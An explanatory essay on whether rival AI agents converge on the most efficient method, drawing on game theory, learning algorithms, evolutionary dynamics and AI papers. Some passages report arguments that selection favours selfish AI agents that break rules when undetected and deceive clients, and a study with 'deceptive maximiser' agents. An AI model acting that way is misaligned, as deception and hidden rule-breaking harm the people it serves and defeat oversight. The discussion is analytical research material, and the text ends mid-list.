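# Whether rival AI agents converge on the more efficient method

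## The claim and what it assumes

Agents that compete for the same thing often come to pursue it in similar ways. Economists study this convergence among firms, biologists among species, and AI researchers now study it among software agents that compete at setting prices, bidding for work or writing code. A common claim is that such rivals will eventually converge on the most efficient method any of them uses, because an agent with a worse method must either abandon it or lose ground to agents with a better one.

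Omohundro (2007) similarly argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on one architecture and show a drive towards efficiency. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* restates the reasoning, an AI has limited time, matter, energy and computing power, so it gets more of what it wants by using them better. An AI would have this reason to improve even without rivals. Competition adds the example of a rival that does better and the danger of losing out to it.

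Suppose two AI agents bid for similar jobs. Only one can win each job, and a job takes the same computing time whichever agent does it. An agent earns 8 per job after costs with method A and 10 with method B. One agent starts with A and the other with B. The claim is that A will disappear.

### Learning, imitation and selection

It could disappear in three ways. The first is learning, in which an agent changes its method because of its own results. The agent with A might try B on a few jobs, earn 10 instead of its usual 8, and keep B. The second is imitation, in which a rival's results prompt the change. The agent with A might never experiment, but notice that its rival earns more and copy what the rival does.

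Selection shifts work to the more efficient method without either agent switching methods. Suppose each job ties up 100 of capital, both agents put all their earnings into further jobs, and the market has room for both to grow. The business that uses A grows by 8% a round and the one that uses B by 10%. If they start equal, the business that uses B is twice the size of the other after 38 rounds, and two-thirds of the work is done with B. Game theorists model this process with the replicator dynamics, an equation in which a method's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average.

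In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) described all three routes for firms. To isolate selection, which he called "environmental adoption", he imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might well call them wise. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, so the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course. Alchian argued that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will prevail without supposing that any firm knows why. It also follows that a market full of B is poor evidence that anyone in it recognised B as better.

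Learning and imitation draw on different information, but they are easy to confuse. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares pricing algorithms in a market where sellers offer an identical good and the one with the lowest price gets every customer. Some of the algorithms need only their own profits. Others also need the rival's price, but they are still learning, because they use it to calculate what they would have earned at other prices. An agent imitates only when it changes because its rival is succeeding. Most, but not all, of the standard algorithms in the comparison reached competitive prices.

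Language models can also learn in this sense. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) set three older OpenAI models against an opponent that played the same optimal strategy in every period, so each model had to find its own best level of production and investment by trial and error. GPT-4 settled more reliably and in fewer periods than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, though this result is based on only three runs. In *CodeClash* (2025), the opponents change too. Rival language models edit their programs, run them against each other in games such as poker or simulated tank combat, and then edit them again. Over 1,680 tournaments, a model's solutions grew less alike from round to round, even against the same opponent in the same game, so repeated revision in response to results does not by itself make methods similar.

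Rivals that imitate one another do not always converge. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes a simulated market in which competing language-model agents copied one another but also tried to set themselves apart. Product quality rose overall, and the leaders pulled further ahead.

With AI agents, the imitator may be the user rather than the agent. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models pairs of users who tell each other which language model they use, what attitude they have given it and roughly how satisfied they are with the payoff. They cannot share the strategy their agent plays, because users usually cannot see it. A user who copies a peer with a higher payoff therefore replaces their own agent with one that has the peer's model and attitude but a freshly drawn strategy, which may differ from the one that produced that payoff.

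### What the terms mean

A method is a way of pursuing a goal, and an agent can change its method while keeping the same goal. In game theory, the usual word is strategy. Rivals are agents whose success leaves less, or nothing, for the others; the two bidders are rivals because the number of jobs is limited. An agent's payoff is the amount of its goal that it gets from a method, given what the others do. The payoff of 10 for B, for example, applies to a market in which the other agent uses A.

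"Efficient" and "effective" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but the claim depends on distinguishing them, as the quality-management standard ISO 9000 does. ERA's *Efficiency*, from the glossary of the EU's railway agency, reproduces the standard's definition of efficiency as the relationship between the result achieved and the resources used. ERA's *Effectiveness* defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation achieves the results it planned. For rivals, the result that matters is how they do against each other. So a method is efficient if it yields more of what the agent wants from the same resources, and effective if it yields a better result against the rivals actually present.

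In a market for jobs, the more efficient method can be less effective, earning more per job but less overall. Suppose method B earns 10 a job and method A earns 8, but clients tend to accept the first bid they see and B's bids come in late. Out of every ten jobs, the agent with B wins three and the agent with A wins seven. B's user earns 30, while A's user earns 56.

### Becoming alike and becoming better

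Agents converge when their methods become more alike over time. The claim that they converge on the best method is stronger, and people often mistake evidence of growing similarity for evidence of this stronger claim. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations were still becoming more similar, but through processes that did not necessarily make them more efficient.

Something similar happened with AI agents in *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events for agents to forecast. In one demonstration, three identical copies of the model DeepSeek V3.2 competed with one another. Their predictions drifted towards the group's average, whereas copies that ran alone drifted apart. This happened even though the competing agents had been told that the scoring rule rewarded forecasts that differed informatively from the crowd's. Their accuracy was about the same as when they ran alone. This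 was a single simple demonstration with one model, but it shows that agents can become more alike without becoming more accurate.

Even if rivals do improve, they can converge only on the best method that somebody has tried. Alchian compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner present wins even if everyone is loafing.

Two agents can also behave alike but be implemented differently. For example, they may quote the same price for every job even though one reads it from a table and the other simulates the client's budget. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs to fight one another, and found that the programs grew alike in how they performed while their code stayed as varied as before. If B's advantage lies in how the agent works inside, an observer can learn little from matching bids about whether the agent with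 A has switched to B.

### When switching pays

So far the move from A to B has cost nothing. Let it cost 150, for new tools and for rewriting the agent's procedures. B brings in 2 more per job, so the agent recovers the cost only after 150 / 2 = 75 jobs. If it has 60 jobs left before its contract ends, it compares:

- staying with A: 60 × 8 = 480;
- switching to B: 60 × 10 − 150 = 450.

The agent does better by 30 if it stays with the worse method, even if it knows everything about B. With 100 jobs left, it should switch, because staying yields 800 and switching yields 850. In general, with *n* jobs left, an advantage of *d* per job and a switching cost of *c*, the agent should switch only if *n* × *d* is greater than *c*.

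The cost could also be lower earnings while the agent gets used to B. If the first 30 jobs under B bring in only 5 each and the rest bring in 10, then 60 jobs yield 150 + 300, or 450 again. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) includes this concern in a model of competing sellers. The sellers choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn, and they count the profit that accumulates during learning, because learning can be costly. Under some market conditions they always gain by speeding up, while under others they settle on an intermediate speed.

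Doubt about B makes switching even harder to justify. Suppose the agent sees only an even chance that it would earn 10 per job with B, and otherwise expects the same 8 as before. Its expected advantage is then 1 per job, so a switch that it cannot reverse now takes 150 jobs to break even.

The agent is still subject to selection. Over its 60 jobs it earns 480, while the agent that had B from the start earns 600, so it falls behind even though staying with its method was the right decision.

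### Efficient for whom

Suppose B earns the extra 2 by using client data in a way that the contracts forbid. An agent that cares only about earnings still values B at 10 and A at 8. Another agent also wants to honour its contracts and would give up 3 per job to do so, so it values B at 7 and considers A the more efficient method. Better information about B's earnings would not change its ranking, because it already has those earnings right.

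This follows from how efficiency is defined. The economist Paul Heyne, writing for Econlib, pointed out that in purely physical terms every process is perfectly efficient, because as much comes out as went in. An engineer who rates one machine above another counts only the useful work, and "useful" is a value judgement. Heyne then asked whose valuations to use. An observer who scores both bidders by earnings will call A inferior, but that applies the first agent's goal to the second.

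Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* for the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a sufficiently capable agent would not necessarily adopt the money-making view or the law-abiding one, and the two bidders could be equally capable and still disagree about B permanently.

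### Four conditions

Four things must be true for an agent to switch from A to B by learning or imitation, and for B then to remain dominant.

1. The agent can tell that B is better. Alchian doubted that trial and error usually gets this far. The agent must be able to class each trial as a success or a failure, and the path to the best method must rise all the way, because a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the heap. In a changing environment the comparison itself breaks down. An agent that never tries B may hold a false belief about it that fits everything it observes, a state that game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Watching others is no sure remedy, because long success can be luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel: if two million Parisians paired off to toss coins,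 once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its scores drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

2. It can carry B out. The agent may lack the skill, the data or the hardware, or it may see what B earns and not how B works. Some arguments about AI simply grant this condition, as Paul Christiano did under the name paulfchristiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where he supposed for the sake of argument that humans have an analogue of any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence.

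3. It would accept B. The agent's goal may rule B out, as with the forbidden data, or the cost of switching may exceed the gain over the time it has left.

4. B stays better once rivals use it too. Suppose B owes its 10 to cheap computing time at night. When both agents buy that time its price goes up, and B earns each of them 7. The agent with A does better to stay where it is, at 8, and the market comes to rest with one agent on each method.

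Selection does not require the agent using A to meet the first three conditions, because that agent can shrink even if it cannot recognise B or will not use it. Selection does require that some agent has already found B and that the fourth condition holds in full.

### Three views

On the first view, rivals converge on the more efficient method, B. As they compete for jobs, the agent using method A either switches to B or loses so much work that its choice of method no longer matters.

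On the second view, rivals converge on whatever method wins against the rivals actually present, efficient or not. If early bids win the jobs, both agents end up with A, despite B's extra 2 per job.

The third view is that rivals often keep different or inferior methods. One agent stays with A and the other with B for as long as they are observed, or both stay with A because neither has found a reason to try anything else.

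## The case that rivals converge on the more efficient method

### An agent that removes its own waste

Omohundro's argument that an AI has reason to improve itself even without rivals reappears in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he applies it to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The part about efficiency is clearest in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), and it runs roughly as follows:

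1. An agent has a goal, and it achieves more of that goal if it has more resources, such as energy, memory or computing time.
2. Its present method wastes some of those resources.
3. The agent can find a less wasteful method and adopt it, if necessary by rewriting its own code.
4. It pays for finding and adopting the new method once, and gains from it for as long as it operates.
5. The change leaves its goal as it was.

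Therefore the agent has a reason to make the change, and the sooner it does so, the more it gains.

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If the robot makes its search algorithm more efficient, it benefits in every later game. The same reasoning applies to the bidder that earns 8 per job with method A and could earn 10 with method B.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The premise fails for an agent with too few jobs left to recover the resources it would use in switching, but an agent that expects to work indefinitely will eventually recover whatever a one-off switch uses. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, accepted that there is a limit, saying that a self-improving system would want to remove all its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. An agent could also waste resources on deciding how to save them, then on deciding how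 to decide, and so on. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, replied that this regress stops by itself, because at some point the agent expects to gain more by acting than by thinking further.

The Stanford talk also describes how an agent would avoid waste. Suppose two of its programs share a fixed amount of memory, and one more megabyte would save the first program 3 seconds and the second program 1 second. Moving a megabyte from the second to the first then saves about 2 seconds overall. The agent should keep moving memory until an extra megabyte would save the same time in either program. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to everything an agent can divide among its parts, including learning time, processors and the effort of proving theorems. When he wrote that self-improving systems converge on one architecture, he meant that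 they would all follow principles of this kind. Agents with different goals could follow the same principle and still divide their resources quite differently, though two bidders with the same goal and the same options have less room to differ.

Rivals add limited pressure towards efficiency in Omohundro's account. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles, and a competitor can make money from it. But competitors and natural selection remove only the flaws that somebody is exploiting now. Omohundro argued that an agent that inspects its own design would look for every flaw that somebody might exploit one day. If he is right, self-inspection could make an agent more efficient than competition would.

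An agent can converge on the more efficient method only if it can recognise that the method is better. For well-defined computing problems, Omohundro cited a 2002 result by Marcus Hutter, who described a program that spends almost all its time running the best algorithm found so far and the rest searching for a proof that another is better. On large enough problems, it takes no more than about five times as long as the fastest algorithm there is. Omohundro said the result was not directly practical. Winning jobs from a rival is also a different kind of problem, because a bidder can't prove how much a method will earn and has to find out from results.

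### Learning from results

Computer scientists have studied how well an agent can do this when it starts out knowing nothing about its methods. A standard procedure is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, in which the agent gives every method a weight and lowers the weights of methods that do badly:

1. Give each of the *N* methods a weight of 1.
2. Pick a method at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
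3. Observe the loss that each method would have brought in this round, on a scale from 0 to 1, including the methods not picked.
4. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a small number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the bidder can earn anything from 0 to 20 on a job, and its loss is the shortfall from 20, divided by 20. Method A earns 8, so its loss is 0.6. Method B earns 10, so its loss is 0.5. The bidder begins by picking B half the time. With a learning rate of about 0.074, which suits a run of 1,000 jobs, the probability that it picks B rises to 68% after 100 jobs and 98% after 500.

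The algorithm is useful because it comes with a guarantee. An agent's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single method over the same rounds. If the agent sets the learning rate to √(8 ln *N* / *T*) for a run of *T* rounds, its regret is at most

√(*T* ln *N* / 2),

however the losses vary from round to round.

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. That sum can never be smaller than the weight of the best method, so it stays fairly large if some method does well. It also shrinks in every round, and it shrinks faster the more the agent expects to lose. Together, these facts imply that regret is at most ln *N* / *η* + *ηT* / 8. Raising the learning rate *η* reduces the first term, which comes from starting out ignorant, but increases the second, which comes from overreacting to single rounds. The learning rate above minimizes the bound.

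For two methods and 1,000 jobs, the bound is √(1,000 × 0.693 / 2), or about 18.6. Each use of A adds 0.1 more to the agent's loss than a use of B would, so in expectation the agent uses A at most 18.6 / 0.1 = 186 times. If the gap is exactly 0.1 on every job, it uses A about 93 times. The bound is looser because it also covers losses that an adversary has arranged to mislead the agent.

The guarantee gets stronger over more jobs. Over 100,000 jobs, with the learning rate reset for the longer run, the agent uses A at most 1,862 times, or under 2% of the total. The bound on regret grows slowly with the number of methods, roughly tripling when there are 1,000 methods instead of two.

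All of this depends on step 3, in which the agent sees what *both* methods would have earned. An agent that has just done a job with A knows what A earned but can only guess what B would have earned. If a rival uses B on similar jobs and its earnings are visible, the agent can compare the two methods every round without risking a job on an experiment.

Without such a rival, the agent must try both methods itself. Exp3, a version of the algorithm for this case, corrects for the results the agent does not see. Its standard guarantee for two methods is weaker by a factor of about 2.8. Over 1,000 jobs, that would allow up to 527 uses of A, so the agent has no assurance of doing better than a coin toss. It needs eight times as many jobs to get the same assurance about its error rate as an agent that can watch its rival.

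But visible results also give each agent a reason to let another try B first, since it can learn from the other's results. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reviews economic models in which this free-riding reduces total exploration below what is best for the group. The experimental evidence is mixed, though in several studies people did explore less in groups. So visibility should speed up the move to B once some agent is using it, but it may delay B's first use.

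### Copying a rival

An imitator can manage with much less information than the multiplicative-weights algorithm requires. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, considered individuals who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, an individual sees one other individual's action and payoff, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs from one round to the next, whatever payoffs the actions yield. He found that the best is the proportional imitation rule, which is to copy only an individual who did better, with a probability equal to the difference between the two payoffs divided by the range of possible payoffs.

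For the bidders, the range is 20 and the difference is 2. Each time the agent with A sees its rival's result, it switches to B with a probability of 2 / 20 = 0.1, so the switch takes ten rounds on average. The agent with B never switches to A.

In a large population, the same rule produces the replicator dynamics. Let *x* be the share of agents that use B. An agent with A happens to observe an agent with B with probability *x*, and then copies it with probability 0.1. Since agents with A make up 1 − *x* of the population, B's share rises in each round by

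0.1 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

The average payoff is 8 + 2*x*, so B's advantage over the average is 2 × (1 − *x*). B's share therefore grows in proportion to that advantage, as the replicator equation requires, even though no agent knows the average or how common B is.

The reason for having an agent copy a more successful rival only 10% of the time is that the rival may have been lucky. Suppose A always earns 8, while B now earns 20 with a probability of 45% and otherwise nothing. B is still better, with an average of 9, but agents that copy anyone who did better will abandon it. When an agent using A meets one using B, B earns more 45% of the time and A earns more 55% of the time. More agents therefore switch from B to A than the reverse, and in a large population everyone ends up with the worse method.

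Proportional imitation avoids this by giving more weight to large differences. The agent with A switches with probability 0.45 × 12 / 20 = 0.27, and the agent with B with probability 0.55 × 8 / 20 = 0.22. The net movement towards B is 0.05, which equals the difference between the averages (1) divided by the range (20).

Agents do not need to see what their rivals earn. Schlag described another rule that produces the same average movement, in which an agent is more likely to copy when its own payoff is lower. In the original example, an agent that earned 8 would copy whatever it saw with probability 12/20, and one that earned 10 would do so with probability 10/20. The difference between the two probabilities is again 0.1, though the agents switch far more often than they need to.

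Schlag's convergence result applies to large populations and is much weaker for two agents. If one agent starts with the lucky version of B and the other with the worse method, one eventually copies the other, and then neither has anything else to copy. The chance that they settle on B is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.22), or 55%. In the other 45% of cases, both finish with the worse method even though they follow the best possible imitation rule. In a large population such accidents largely cancel out, and with a probability close to one most individuals end up with the best action that anyone was using at the start.

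### A tournament of learners

Schlag's individuals could only copy. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a computer tournament, with a first prize of €10,000, that tested how copying fares when agents can also experiment. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs, most did not, and individual payoffs changed at random from time to time.

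In each round an agent made one of three moves. *Innovate* revealed the true payoff of a random behaviour it did not yet know. *Observe* gave it an error-prone view of another agent's behaviour and payoff. *Exploit* performed a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned a payoff. An agent lived for 50 rounds on average. When it died, another agent's offspring replaced it, usually inheriting the parent's strategy. Agents with higher average payoffs over their lives were more likely to be the parent. Learning strategies therefore spread by selection, while agents spread behaviours by copying one another.

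The strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together. The winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers altered *discountmachine* to learn only by innovating, it finished last among the ten. Neither the organisers nor their expert committee had expected copying to do so well, since observing took an agent as much time as innovating. In the first stage, 53% of observing moves taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw.

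Copying won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If the average payoff of all behaviours is 1, an agent that innovates can expect to find a behaviour worth 1. With the distribution of payoffs used in the tournament, the better of two randomly discovered behaviours is worth 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth about 2.3. An agent that copies therefore gets the result of another agent's search without doing the searching. In simulations where the organisers removed agents' tendency to perform their best known behaviour, copying did poorly.

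The best strategies also spent few rounds learning, and used those rounds when payoffs had dropped, a sign that the environment had changed. The top two gave more weight to recent information than to old.

If a competent rival has tried several methods and kept B, the bidder using A can treat that choice as evidence in B's favour, even if it knows little about B's earnings. In the tournament, copying remained the best way to learn even when the organisers made observed payoffs very inaccurate.

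Good behaviours spread in the tournament, but the learning strategies that did best against the others tended to earn less when a whole population used them. Rendell and colleagues describe a parasitic effect in which agents that copy rely on the discoveries of agents that innovate. Once the copiers have displaced the innovators, new behaviours enter the population only through copying errors.

People who compete by writing programs also copy whoever is ahead. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analysed contests in which entrants could reuse one another's code. Every entry except the first in each contest contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8% of entries had at least 50% new lines. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the entry leading at the time. Two entries from the same contest shared 200 lines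 on average, compared with 8 for two entries from different contests, so the programming language did not explain the overlap. The contests favoured imitation in a way that many markets do not, since entrants could see both the leader's score and the code that achieved it.

Rendell and colleagues' tournament left out this kind of gradual improvement on other people's work. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a follow-up tournament, with a €25,000 prize, that included it. Collective improvement favoured blind copying and conformity, so agents are likely to become alike, but there is less assurance that they are copying the best method available.

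### Growing faster

In the earlier example of selection, the business using B grows by 10% a round and the one using A grows by 8%. How many rounds would B take to go from a tiny share of the market to nearly all of it?

The calculation is simplest with odds. If B's share is *x*, its odds are *x* / (1 − *x*), so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. In continuous time, the replicator equation for two methods with growth rates *a* and *b* is

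d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (*b* − *a*).

Dividing both sides by *x* × (1 − *x*) gives the rate of change of the log-odds, which is *b* − *a*. The log-odds of the better method rise by the payoff gap in every period, whatever the method's current share.

For B's market share to go from 1% to 99%, its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, so their logarithm must rise by 2 × ln 99, or about 9.19. With a gap of 0.02, this takes 9.19 / 0.02, or about 460 periods. If the businesses reinvest only once a round, as in the original example, it takes about 501. A gap of 0.1 shortens the time to about 92 periods. Cutting B's starting share a hundredfold, to 0.01%, lengthens the 460 periods only by half, to about 690.

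Learning and imitation follow nearly the same law. When an agent learns by multiplicative weights, its log-odds of picking B, the more efficient method, rise each round by the learning rate times the gap in losses. In a large population of proportional imitators, the log-odds of B rise by about 0.1 a round, so B's share goes from 1% to 99% in about 92 rounds.

Imitation is about five times as fast as selection here, though B earns the same extra 2 per job in both cases. The speed of imitation depends on how large that 2 is relative to the range of possible payoffs, which is 20, while the speed of selection depends on how large it is relative to the 100 of capital that each job ties up. Selection can therefore be very slow when capital is large compared with the advantage. 501 rounds take less than a year and a half if each lasts a day, but about 125 years if each lasts a quarter, and by then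 the jobs will probably have changed.

A's share falls towards zero even if B's advantage over A varies with what the rivals do, as long as that advantage never falls below some positive minimum. The log-odds of B against A then rise by at least that minimum in each period, without limit. Such a minimum always exists when there are finitely many strategies and B strictly dominates A, meaning that B does better whatever the rivals do. Under the replicator dynamics, strictly dominated strategies therefore die out, provided that the strategy that dominates them was present at the start. Once A has gone, a strategy that was good only against A may itself become dominated and die out too. Under some other plausible dynamics, dominated strategies can survive.

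### Markets as selectors

Economists call their version of this argument the market selection hypothesis. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Friedman drew a bolder conclusion from it than Alchian had. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers' reasons for acting, because firms that happen to act that way will prosper and expand while others will lose resources. He compared this to predicting an expert billiards player's shots by supposing that the player knows the mathematics of the table.

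Friedman gave no proof, and a business that earns more does not always grow faster. If the owner of the business that uses B withdraws a quarter of its earnings, it still earns 10% a round but grows by only 7.5%. The business that uses A earns 8%, reinvests all of it and gradually takes over the market.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when the hypothesis holds for traders who disagree about the future. They assumed that total resources stay within bounds and that markets are complete, meaning traders can insure against every risk. If the traders are also equally patient, the share of consumption going to those with less accurate beliefs shrinks toward zero. Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

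However, patience can outweigh accuracy. When the same kinds of event recur with fixed probabilities, a trader's long-run prospects depend on the logarithm of its discount factor minus its relative entropy, a measure of the error in its beliefs. The discount factor is the value the trader places on a unit of consumption in the next period relative to one now. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets paid in each period. One trader knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95. Another believes heads has a probability of 60% and has a discount factor of 0.97. The second trader's error subtracts about 0.0204 from its prospects, but its extra patience adds ln(0.97 / 0.95), or about 0.0208, so it survives and the first trader dwindles away.

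When traders cannot insure against some risks, the hypothesis can fail even if all traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley showed that traders with false beliefs can then drive out traders with true ones, for example because their false beliefs lead them to save more.

These results about beliefs also apply to the two bidders. Market competition favors whatever makes an agent's share grow. A more efficient method increases its user's share if the user reinvests as much as its rivals do. Friedman's conclusion therefore needs an extra assumption about saving. That assumption is reasonable for software agents instructed to expand, but less so for agents whose owners collect the profits.

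### A gap that lasts

Learning and imitation need information about the payoff gap, and selection needs time, but all three need the gap to last. The regret bound, for instance, holds for any pattern of losses, but it limits the use of A only because A's loss is 0.1 higher in every round.

The cheap night-time computing from the previous section shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that in a large market A always earns 8 per job, while B earns 13 when hardly anyone uses it, falling linearly to 7 when everyone does. At first the log-odds of B rise faster than they did before. But B's advantage shrinks as it spreads, and reaches zero when five-sixths of the market uses it. Beyond that, B earns less than A and its share falls back. A therefore keeps a sixth of the market, however long the agents compete and however well they know both payoffs.

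## The case that rivals converge on what wins, which may be less efficient

The cheap night-time computing in the last example stopped being profitable once enough rivals had adopted it. But rivals can also converge on a method that leaves them all poorer, if each new user still gains by taking earnings from the others.

### A method that wins and wastes

Return to the bidders whose clients tend to accept the first bid they see. Method A earns 8 a job to B's 10, but wins seven jobs out of ten against it. If both agents use the same method, each wins five. An agent's earnings from every ten jobs are then:

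| | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 40 | 56 |
| Agent uses B | 30 | 50 |

An agent earns more with A whatever its rival does, so A strictly dominates B. Both agents therefore use A and earn 40 each, though each would earn 50 if both used B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means choosing the method that is better for both (here B) and defecting means choosing the one that is better for oneself (here A).

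Learning, imitation and selection all lead to A. An agent that learns by multiplicative weights compares what each method would have earned against its rival's choice, and A earns more in every round. An imitator copies A because it earns 56 while B earns 30. In a large market of such bidders, A's advantage grows from 6 when hardly anyone uses it to 10 when nearly everyone does, so A spreads faster and faster while average earnings fall from 50 to 40.

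Rivals can keep using B if they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each agent uses B until its rival uses A, and then uses A permanently. An agent that switches to A first gains 6 on the current ten jobs but loses 10 on every later ten. If the probability of another ten jobs is *δ* each time, the expected later loss is 10 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds the gain when *δ* is above 0.375. Both agents can then stay with the efficient method out of self-interest, provided each can see what the other did and expects the other to retaliate. Always using A is also an equilibrium, so repeated dealings don't guarantee that the agents will use B.

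### A better protocol that nobody adopts

Rivals can also get stuck with a worse method when no one gains at another's expense. Suppose two agents that compete for jobs must also exchange data. A new protocol earns each agent 10 if both use it, but an agent that uses it alone earns 0. An agent that uses the old protocol earns 8 whichever protocol the other uses.

If an agent thinks its rival will adopt the new protocol with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from adopting it and 8 from keeping the old one. It should switch only if *p* is above 0.8. An agent that is 75% sure its rival will switch should therefore keep the old protocol, even though both agents know that the new one is better.

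This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both agents use the old protocol and one where both use the new one, since neither agent gains by switching alone. The new protocol is payoff-dominant because both agents get more when they both use it. The old one is risk-dominant because an agent that thinks its rival is equally likely to use either protocol expects 8 from the old one and 5 from the new one.

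In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied which equilibrium survives when agents usually choose whatever is currently doing best but occasionally pick something else at random. Young independently reached a similar result that year in *The Evolution of Conventions*. As *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) summarises, several states may be stable, but some are more robust to random errors than others. When errors are very rare, a population spends almost all its time in the most robust state. In games with two methods and two strict equilibria, that is the risk-dominant one.

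The argument depends on how many errors it takes to move a group from one protocol to the other. Suppose each of eleven agents looks at how many of the eleven used the new protocol last time. The new protocol is worth using only if more than 80% did, which means at least nine. If everyone uses the old protocol, nine agents must err at once before the rest want to switch, whereas three errors are enough to send a group that uses the new protocol back to the old one.

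If each agent errs in 1% of rounds, three or more err together about once in 6,400 rounds, and nine or more about once in 2 × 10¹⁶. The group can therefore leave the new protocol fairly easily but will hardly ever return to it.

The outcome depends on how the old protocol performs alone. If it also earned 0 without a partner, an agent would switch whenever 10*p* exceeded 8 × (1 − *p*), or *p* exceeded about 0.44. The new protocol would then be risk-dominant as well as more efficient, and rare errors would favour it. The theory therefore predicts trouble for methods that work well only when others use them too, if they compete with methods that work tolerably well alone. It does not predict that inefficient methods win in general.

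The predicted convergence may also take too long to matter. In a group of 101 agents that all use the new protocol, 21 must err at the same time to bring the old one back, which at the same error rate happens about once in 10²¹ rounds. In practice, the group would keep whichever protocol it started with. The prediction can also fail if agents make mistakes in how they learn as well as in what they choose. A population may then be able to leave an equilibrium one agent at a time, and the risk-dominant equilibrium does not always win.

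### Hendrycks on selection

The bidders' dilemma concerns two methods in one market. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made a much broader argument about which AI systems will come to have the most influence. It has two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to give rise to selfish behaviour.

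He concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He granted that selection in biology sometimes produces cooperation, as among ants, but argued that AI development is not such a case.

Selection in Hendrycks's sense requires that AI systems vary, that later systems retain traits of earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. Developers meet all three conditions when they build different systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. The number of generations matters more than the number of years, and Hendrycks expected AI generations to be extremely short. A careful developer cannot stop the process alone, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete the altruistic ones.

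*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system that automates a task and puts many people out of work is selfish in this sense, even if it has no malice and no concept of a human. Its method may also be very efficient for the company that runs it, so Hendrycks's winners may be efficient, but not for everyone they affect.

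He expects selfish systems to win mainly because they have more options. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can obey the law whenever that works best, and break it when it would gain by doing so undetected. The bidder that refused to misuse client data is like the first agent.

An extra option can hurt an agent that deals with others, because they respond to what it might do, though it never hurts an agent that acts alone and chooses well. Clients may prefer a bidder they know will not misuse their data, and avoid one that would if it could escape notice. But the scrupulous bidder benefits only if clients can tell the two apart, and Hendrycks expects successful agents to deceive.

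### Agents that can commit themselves

Software agents may be able to tell each other apart in a way people can't, because one program can read another. Suppose the two bidders exchange programs before they bid, and one submits a program that uses B if the rival's program is identical to it and A otherwise. If the rival submits the same program, both earn 50, but if it submits any other, it faces A and earns at most 40. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so both use the efficient method even if they will never meet again. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

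Agents that can make credible commitments can avoid outcomes they all dislike. This is the main reply to the claim that competition among capable agents must end in mutual harm. Credible commitments would also solve the protocol problem, because each agent could commit to switching if the other did. The version above is fragile, since changing a single character makes the programs differ. Theorists have designed sturdier programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program's behaviour meets a suitable condition.

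*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested what language models do with this opportunity. It first checked whether models could read strategic code. Given 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best model, o4-mini, predicted whether a program would cooperate throughout ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated, and was right in 88% of cases. When every name in the code was scrambled, it was right in 84%.

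They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each pairing lasted ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds. Between stages, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The agents came in three types:

- payoff maximisers, which simply sought the highest score;
- cooperative maximisers, which sought a high score without deceiving or exploiting anyone;
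- deceptive maximisers, which could mislead the opponent where that helped.

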